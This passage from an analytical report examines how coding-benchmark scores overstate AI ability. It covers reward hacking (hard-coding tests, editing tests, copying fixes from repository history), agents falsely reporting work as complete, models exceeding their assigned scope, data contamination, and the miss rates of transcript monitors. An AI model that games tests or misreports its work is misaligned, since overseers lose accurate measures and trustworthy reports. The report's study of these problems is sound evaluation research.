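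GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed answer. Small differences in the set-up had large effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% when it was told to stop and report flawed tests. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, letting GPT-5 hand the task to a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

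GPT-5's rate of 76% on impossible tasks is closer to a measure of what the model does when it can't succeed honestly. It doesn't mean that 76% of the model's ordinary passes are false, because it can often complete ordinary tasks honestly. The effect of the instructions makes scores harder to compare, since two companies could run the same model on the same benchmark with different prompts and get different shares of false passes.

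### Visible examples and unseen cases

Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered features one at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The hidden tests combined features in ways the specification already required. All the models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one.

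Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. A model that tried and failed to make joining and grouping work together would show the same gap as one that memorised the tests. The difference matters little to forecasters, because the visible score is too high either way.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents from written requirements, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Ten of the tasks started from an empty folder. Each came with two example cases, and six unseen cases tested requirements that the examples left out. Of the 50 runs on these tasks, 11 finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 runs, so a high score on the examples did not indicate a better agent.

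Only one of the 11 had hard-coded its two examples. Much of the trouble was that the programs were unreliable. Of the runs on unseen cases that Wang and colleagues traced, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. When they allowed more time per case and required a working agent, the averages were 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on unseen cases. Two examples are also a far weaker check than the dozens of tests in a typical SWE-bench task.

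In another set of tasks, the coding agents had to improve an existing agent's benchmark score, using examples from the same pool as the unseen cases. The average gain was 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the unseen cases. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched tasks by keyword to instructions written for the visible categories. The score rose 59.4 points on the examples and fell 15.1 on the unseen cases. AI research often involves improving a system against a visible score, so this failure could carry over to it directly.

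### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided all acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the models' success rate by the maintainers' standard was 24 percentage points below their test score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

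Half is probably too high an estimate of false passes. Some rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but others fixed it in poor style. The models also couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor could, and the newest model dated from 2025. In an earlier check on different tasks, METR (2025) estimated that patches that passed the human-written tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job. This suggests that the patches were mostly usable but unfinished.

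### Correcting a score

If *S* is the reported pass rate and *f* is the share of passes that are false, then

$$S_{\text{true}} = S\,(1-f).$$

If scores rise from 60% to 80% while the share of passes that are false rises from 10% to 25%, true success rises from 54% to 60%. The other 14 points of the 20-point gain are additional false passes.

If the share had stayed at 10%, true success would have gone from 54% to 72%. A constant share reduces every score, and every gain in points, by the same proportion, so a straight trend stays straight, whereas a rising share makes it curve. The table assumes that the reported score rises by 5 points per period and that the share, where it rises, rises evenly.

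| Reported score | True score, share fixed at 10% | True score, share rising from 10% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 65% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| 70% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 59.1% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 60.0% |

In the last column the gain shrinks from 2.1 points in the first period to 0.9 in the last, although the reported gain never changes. The rate of change shows why:

$$\frac{dS_{\text{true}}}{dt} = (1-f)\frac{dS}{dt} - S\,\frac{df}{dt}.$$

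The second term grows with *S*, so a given increase in the share lowers true success more at high scores. If the share had reached 32.5%, true success would not have risen. A falling share raises true success. If the reported score stayed at 80% while the share fell from 25% to 5%, true success would rise from 60% to 76%.

Graders also reject some good work. On 1 of the 27 issues METR checked, its maintainers would have accepted a patch that the grader rejected. Adding back 1 in 27 failures raises the 54% and 60% figures to about 55.5% and 60.7%. The correction would be larger on a benchmark with many faulty tests, such as SWE-Bench Pro.

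METR's data provide only weak evidence that false passes are becoming a larger share of all passes. Success by the maintainers' standard rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, but it would also rise more slowly if the share of false passes stayed constant. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

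### Rates for 2026 models

An audit by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and trains its own model, provides better evidence of a bend. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor then removed the repositories' history, blocked most internet access and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

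Opus 4.8 looked up the fixes for 63% of the bugs it solved, which account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14.1 points. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those bugs without them. For estimating ability, a better value for *f* is therefore around 16% (14.1 divided by 87.1). Even that may be too high, because the seal also stopped the model from reading documentation on the web.

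Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual cover three successive Opus models at their highest effort setting:

| Model | Standard set-up | Sealed set-up | Implied share *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 10.0% |

The standard score rose by 14.8 points and the sealed score by 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access to the answers. For OpenAI's models, by contrast, the gap between the two scores narrowed slightly, from 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 to 3.4 for GPT-5.5.

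Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, looked at newer models. They had language models read the transcripts of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. To call a pass a violation, the judges needed evidence that the model had bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, had done so knowingly, and had done it in a way that bore on the grade. These are the results on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
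|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

A task counts if any of the model's passing runs on it contained a violation, so these rates can't go straight into the formula as *f*. They are also specific to the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 12.8%, and no Claude model in the comparisons exceeded 5%.

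Reward hacking can distort a time horizon even more than a pass rate, because the longest tasks carry so much weight. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is about four and a half doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

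### Defences and what they cost

Hiding the tests works well against special-casing and test editing. Zhong and colleagues found that it cut passes on impossible tasks to near zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks because the models lost useful feedback. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem when they varied the number of examples. With no examples, all three attempts at a PDF translator scored zero on unseen cases, and with two the average was 34.3. Letting models read but not edit the tests preserves the feedback but still allows special-casing. Hiding the tests does not help if the fix itself is on the web.

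A regression gate, such as the Django task's checks on ordinary usernames, is easy to add where a project already has tests. But it catches few of the failures that matter here, because a patch that misses the bug usually leaves the rest of the program intact. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested 15 agents on finding bugs in interactive software. They passed 97.5–100% of the tests for features that already worked, but the best agent completed only 59% of the tasks.

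Transcript review can reveal copying that is invisible in the finished code. Luo and colleagues used at least two model judges for every passing run. The second argued against the first, and another model reviewed the run if they disagreed. Even people find such judgements hard. Two of the researchers labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 34 about whether the pass was legitimate, but one was consistently harsher, and their agreement beyond chance was low (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect). Automated monitors also miss many violations on complex work. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, they caught 86–89% of violations on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Review works best if the model's written reasoning is candid, so METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against that reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

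A model's report that it finished a task is not reliable evidence that it did. *AgentSWE* found that 6 of 42 final reports on newly built agents described work as complete when the run's records showed otherwise.

Human grading comes closest to the standard that matters in practice, but it is slow and noisy. METR's four paid maintainers reviewed patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and they rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Reviews like these are too slow for a training run that needs grades for eight attempts at each of thousands of tasks.

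### Have better graders solved the problem?

Someone who trusts coding scores could argue from Luo and colleagues' results for the latest models that the problem is going away. Other evidence supports this. Luo and colleagues cite a project in which one model attacked graders and another repaired them, which cut successful attacks on KernelBench, a set of chip-programming tasks, from 62% to zero. OpenAI tests whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a second-hand account of the results. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still had hack rates of 37.5% and 20.0% in two versions of a test with impossible coding problems, and *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, lists these as the lowest among the models compared.

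The fall on SWE-Bench Pro isn't explained by which tasks the newer models passed, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Better tests are also an unlikely explanation, because all the models faced the same version of the benchmark. Across all five benchmarks, most of the drop was in copying from repository history, where OpenAI's count fell from 84 cases to 1 and Anthropic's from 33 to 7. Luo and colleagues did not hold access to that history or to the web constant between models, so the newer models may have stopped looking for answers or may have had fewer available to find.

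Zero violations in 96 tasks is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. In June, before Astra's release, METR warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour might increase its concern, since a model could have learned to evade detection. Neither source shows that Astra has learned to do this.

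Repairs to a benchmark can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. Luo and colleagues describe one task where a patch blocked a recorded exploit that read the answer from the repository's history. The exploit failed when replayed, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. On another task, three models had passed by downloading a reference file. After the repair, only one of nine new attempts passed.

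Lower rates of reward hacking make scores more meaningful but trends harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. Someone who saw only the pass rates would conclude that the newer model was worse at coding. Applying a discount estimated from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would understate the newer model's ability even more, so the share of false passes has to be estimated separately for each model.

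## Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark

A model can solve a benchmark's tasks without exploiting the grader and still get a misleading score because it was trained on the same tasks or very similar ones. How misleading the score is depends on how similar the tasks were.

### Four degrees of closeness

The Django username repair can illustrate the range:

| Training material | Example | What a higher benchmark score then reflects |
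|---|---|---|
| The test problem itself | The Django issue and its fix | Recall of this answer |
| A near copy | An email checker in another project that accepts a trailing line break for the same reason | Recall of one trick, perhaps with some wider learning |
| The same format and source | Thousands of other closed issues from popular Python projects, with hidden tests | Skill at this type of task |
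| The same broad kind of task | Bug repair in private codebases and other languages | Skill at repairing software |

Score gains from training on test problems or near copies of them are inflation, because a benchmark score is supposed to indicate how well a model does on problems it hasn't seen. Gains from practising the same broad kind of task are legitimate learning. Most of the dispute is about training on problems with the same format and source as the benchmark's. A model that has practised on thousands of Django issues is better at fixing Django issues, but a forecaster who treats its score as a measure of general engineering ability will overestimate the model.

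Near copies of benchmark problems are common in training data and hard to filter out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training item as a near copy if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They searched about 260 GB of the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found near copies of every test problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a programming-contest benchmark. The usual filters look for matching strings of text, and the best one removed only 6.5% of the near copies.

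Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of the MBPP problems and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, as an outside check.

| Further training | Copied half | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Near copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that were not copies | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

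Training on exact copies of half the benchmark problems mostly helped with those problems. Training on near copies helped almost as much with the other half, and seems to have helped even more on HumanEval, although that gain is only about twice its standard error. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, training on near copies of half the problems raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because the model started near chance there. So it is a little too harsh to dismiss all gains from near copies as inflation, at least for code.

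Spiesberger and colleagues also raise the objection to their own project that developers may not need models that generalise far if they can include all common tasks in the training data. This argument is reasonable for a bug-fixing tool but weaker for research, where nobody has yet solved many of the worthwhile problems.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, after three software engineers had reviewed each one. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

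The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't specify. One of these tasks came from a change to SymPy, a Python mathematics library, that fixed three bugs. The task described only one of the bugs, but the tests covered all three.

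The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500-task benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

Training gave some models information about the solutions that was missing from the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If memorization explains all 31 passes, it added 6.2 points to the model's benchmark score. The effect could be smaller if the model guessed some of the details, or larger because remembering a fix also helps on tasks with sound tests.

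OpenAI looked for exposure more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference fix and could change its approach after each answer. Where a model's answers suggested heavy exposure, a separate judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced some fixes or problem statements in detail. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. Given only the task's identifier for the username repair, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern with `\Z` and the exact line numbers of the change.

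These answers show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores or whether anyone trained on the benchmark's own files. Any recent copy of Django contains the repaired pattern, so a company that trains on public code will expose its models to many of the answers without meaning to.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Five months later, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks:

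| Review | How it worked | Tasks judged broken |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement | 200 (27.4%) |
| Engineers | Five software engineers reviewed each task | 249 (34.1%) |

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share could be higher.

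The best score on these tasks was 80.3%, higher than the number of broken tasks would suggest. Excluding tasks whose main fault was lax tests, which make passing easier, the agents' review found about 23% of the benchmark broken in ways that should make a correct solution fail, and the engineers' review found about 25%. A model that failed all of those tasks and solved everything else would score 75–77%, so the top model must have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or inadequate instructions. It may have guessed an unstated name from the project's conventions, remembered it or looked it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

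### How later training affects leaked data

Most leaks probably happen in pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks comes later, so it could make the model either less or more likely to reproduce the leaked answers.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* with four small models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model on another 25 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One version's data was clean, while the other's included five copies of the test problems from MBPP and GSM8K (a set of school-level mathematics problems) within the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both versions further on clean tasks, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. Any remaining difference between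 the versions should come from the leaked test problems.

The contaminated models' scores jumped soon after they saw the test problems. By the end of pretraining, they had fallen almost to the level of the clean models' scores, so a developer who checked only then would have found almost no inflation. The later training brought the gap back. In all but one case, the contaminated model ended more than 2 points ahead, and the largest gap was about 4 points.

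After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also led by a smaller margin on two benchmarks that had not leaked, HumanEval and GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. The advantage specific to GSM8K shrank as the models got larger with GRPO, but grew with supervised fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked problems acted partly as good training data, and that seeing them in the exact format of the evaluation also helped.

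These differences are small compared with the noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at an accuracy of 50–60% the 95% interval around a difference between two models is nearly 4 points either way. Most of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but nearly all of them point in the same direction, which is better evidence. The training also wasn't repeated with different random seeds. Real leaks can involve many more copies than five.

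Reinforcement learning can also bring out remembered answers when the reward contains no useful information. Earlier researchers had found that some models improved at mathematics even when training rewarded random or wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced this to contamination of MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark. On new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. If training mostly makes a model's existing solutions more reliable, as many of the pass@*k* experiments suggest, it can do the same for memorised ones.

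### Training on the training split

Many benchmarks come with a training split, which developers may use freely, and a test split, which they are supposed to leave alone. The two contain different problems of the same format from the same source. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much better a model would do if its developers cheated and trained on the test split. Their *Oracle Performance Gap* (OPG) is

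$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}},$$

where *P*<sub>test</sub> and *P*<sub>train</sub> are the scores of a model trained on the test split and of one trained on the training split. Both take the same exam, the test split. An OPG of zero means that cheating brought no advantage.

Here are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks and on HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions. The last column gives the OPG when Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

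| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training split | RL on test split | OPG, RL | OPG, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% | 4.7% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% | 32.0% |

With reinforcement learning, models that had never seen the test problems did as well as models trained on them. On HeadQA, both gained about 23 points. A company that removed every test problem from its training data could therefore raise its score as much as one that cheated by training on them, as long as it used enough problems of the same format. Outsiders who searched for leaked problems would find none.

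Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks no longer measure how well a model generalises. An OPG near zero doesn't prove that, because a model that had learned the underlying skill thoroughly would be expected to have one too. To distinguish between these explanations, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five sets increasingly distant from the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set and lost 2.5 on the farthest. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to about two problems and may be noise. The decline in gains with distance is more credible, since it also appeared in a smaller model.

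These numbers may not apply to coding agents. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for code generation, and their models answer single questions instead of working through a repository over many turns.

If practice on the format can raise a score this much, one remedy is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment* does this without using the test answers. To check that a model hadn't just adapted to particular questions, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) trained on half the test data and found almost identical scores on the other half. The method makes comparisons fairer, but it needs the models' weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models.

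### Could a company raise its time horizon this way?

The same worry applies to METR's time horizon, because forecasters rely on it heavily and it depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, makes this argument. During 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. Most of these were probably from HCAST, and the HCAST paper describes the topic of each task. Many of the HCAST tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company that wanted a longer horizon could buy training tasks on those topics from a supplier.

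The post's more serious point is that companies already train heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning for commercial reasons, so they may be targeting METR's tasks unintentionally. It doesn't accuse anyone of doing so deliberately. Of the four degrees, unintentional targeting would be training on the same broad kind of task, or on the same format, without a leak.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. According to the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four hours, a range with only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long. On a suite of 170 tasks, five percentage points is eight or nine tasks.

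The post also argues that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve that METR fits. A METR employee, speaking for himself, replied by fitting a deliberately crude straight line. The trend was still exponential, although the error bars became huge. He said this was because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, while models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated success near each task length without assuming a curve, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then accepted that the curve probably wasn't the problem, and said the match between METR's topics and the companies' priorities was the bigger risk.

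The choice of curve affects the estimates for individual models. In a March note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry tried a range of reasonable alternatives, and the highest estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest. Oddly, when he counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to accommodate failures on very easy tasks and could drop more steeply.

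Thomas Kwa of METR, a lead author of the original paper, replied to the post that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of his list of problems. In a January note for METR (2026), he wrote that the suite lacked enough tasks over two hours. He also acknowledged a possible selection bias, because METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Anything with an automatic grader can become a training environment, so a gradable benchmark avoids overstating real-world performance only if it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. Kwa still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, but he had much less confidence in any single estimate and said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

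In January, METR (2026) released a larger version of the suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of at least eight hours instead of 14. Models have also advanced, so the shortage now affects longer tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

Barry's note includes a partial test for leaks. About 15% of the tasks are public, so he recalculated each model's horizon from the private ones alone. For most models it changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a fall from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public:

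| Public RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, because Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising a number, and he uses the case mainly to show how much a few tasks can matter. Heavy training on optimisation tasks in general would produce the same pattern. Such a gain would still matter for forecasts of AI research, because optimising training runs is part of that research. But it would raise the time horizon more than research ability as a whole, since RE-Bench supplies several of the suite's longest tasks.

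We can't tell from the private tasks whether companies have unintentionally targeted METR's topics. Those tasks cover the same fields as the public ones, so training on machine learning and cybersecurity should raise scores on both. Such targeting seems a poor explanation for the whole trend since 2019, because most of that trend came before companies trained on environments at today's scale. It could more easily have steepened the last two years or so, which are the years forecasters care most about.

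### What a forecaster can check from outside

Companies seldom reveal what they trained on, but outsiders can look for signs of leaks. The simplest way is to compare a model's scores on tasks whose fixes became public before and after its training data ended. The model can't have memorised the later fixes, although it might still find them on the web during the test. A lower score on the newer tasks suggests a leak, but those tasks may just be harder. It helps to test an older model whose training data ended before any of the fixes became public. If it also scores lower on the newer tasks, they are probably harder.

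In an invented example, a model whose training data ends in June scores 60% on tasks from that spring and 45% on tasks from the autumn. An older model, for which both sets are new, scores 40% and 35%. The older model's drop suggests that the autumn tasks are about 5 points harder, so about 10 points of the newer model's 15-point drop could come from spring tasks leaking into its training data.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 paper that tested models on HumanEval and MBPP and found a performance gap of 32–62.5% between the problems most and least similar to their pretraining data. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier contest problems are more likely to have near copies, so part of such a gap may arise because the similar problems are easier.

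Testing a model on a fresh version of a benchmark shows whether it memorised the answers, but not whether it practised the format. To detect that practice, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a comparison much like the transfer ratio. It uses a second benchmark from the same field, and the model must score well above chance on that benchmark.

Private test sets prevent most leaks as long as someone independent holds them. When other companies run open models for METR, it requires them to retain none of its data. A company's internal benchmark is also private, but offers outsiders no such assurance. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how they were vetted.

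In its GPT-5.5 launch announcement, OpenAI reported a score on SWE-Bench Pro with a footnote saying that labs have seen evidence of memorisation on that benchmark. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 reported scores on three versions of SWE-bench, with a footnote saying that the company's screens had flagged some of the problems in them.

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail describing how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks. It would also give a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI's two audits supply much of this, but the company did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside it can recompute a model's score on the roughly 500 SWE-Bench Pro tasks it did not judge broken.

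## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Even when a score gain doesn't come from false passes or leaked answers, it may apply only to the kind of task a company trained on. The direct way to find out is to train a model on one set of tasks and test it on others before and after. Two 2026 studies that did this reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### One training run and six outside benchmarks

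Mehta and colleagues started with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. In 1,000 of their 1,700 tasks, the model had to change a real codebase. In the other 700, it had to build a finished product in a command-line environment, and a hidden program then inspected the product. Experts wrote every task from scratch, and each specification listed requirements that the grader could check one by one. The reward was the share of these checks that passed, but breaking any existing test reduced it to zero. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks earned 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one of 100 existing tests earned nothing.

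The model went through the tasks about once. Mehta and colleagues then compared it with its starting version on six benchmarks that other groups had made:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE (new features in existing projects) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
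| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The model's score rose on all six benchmarks. Four ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness much like the one used in training. Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran in a harness called Terminus 2, and SWE-Marathon ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model hadn't trained in either of those two harnesses, so at least some of what it learned doesn't depend on one set of tools.

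Most of these benchmarks are small. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks could take an expert up to 400 hours, means that the model solved five tasks instead of one. The intervals for three of the six gains include zero. Terminal-Bench 4 is a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The pooled gain over the five independent sets of tasks is 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.0, which is hard to attribute to chance.

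Two of the starting scores came from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the starting model on DeepSWE themselves, in the same harness, it scored 26.5%, compared with the public 31.0%. They used the public figure, which makes their gain look smaller. They did not run the starting model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so some of the 14.6-point gain could come from differences in set-up. Without these two benchmarks, the pooled result is weaker but still significant (p = 0.02).

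The researchers work for Surge AI, which makes tasks like these, so they had a commercial reason to hope for broad gains. But they chose in advance which version of the model to test, tuned no settings on the benchmarks, and reported results from every benchmark they ran. They also found no overlap between the training tasks and the benchmarks, and four of the benchmarks came out after they had collected the tasks.

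To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs by the two models on the same task. The starting model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, with the median failed run passing 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but defined two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put both functions where specified.

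The trained model was also better at checking its work without a reference solution. One task asked for a program that solves an equation in two dimensions. The starting model treated the problem as one-dimensional and tested its solver on data built with the same simplification, so the test couldn't expose the mistake. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, derived the input that would produce it, and checked whether its solver recovered that solution. On another task, the trained model had to write a decompressor but had no compressed files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor. None of the training tasks involved equation solvers or compressors.

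Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work, while its knowledge of each field changed little. The examples fit that reading, but they come from tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model passed, so they make the trained model look more careful than a random sample would. Across all the DeepSWE tasks, the median run length fell from 150 steps to 98.

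### Little transfer within one codebase

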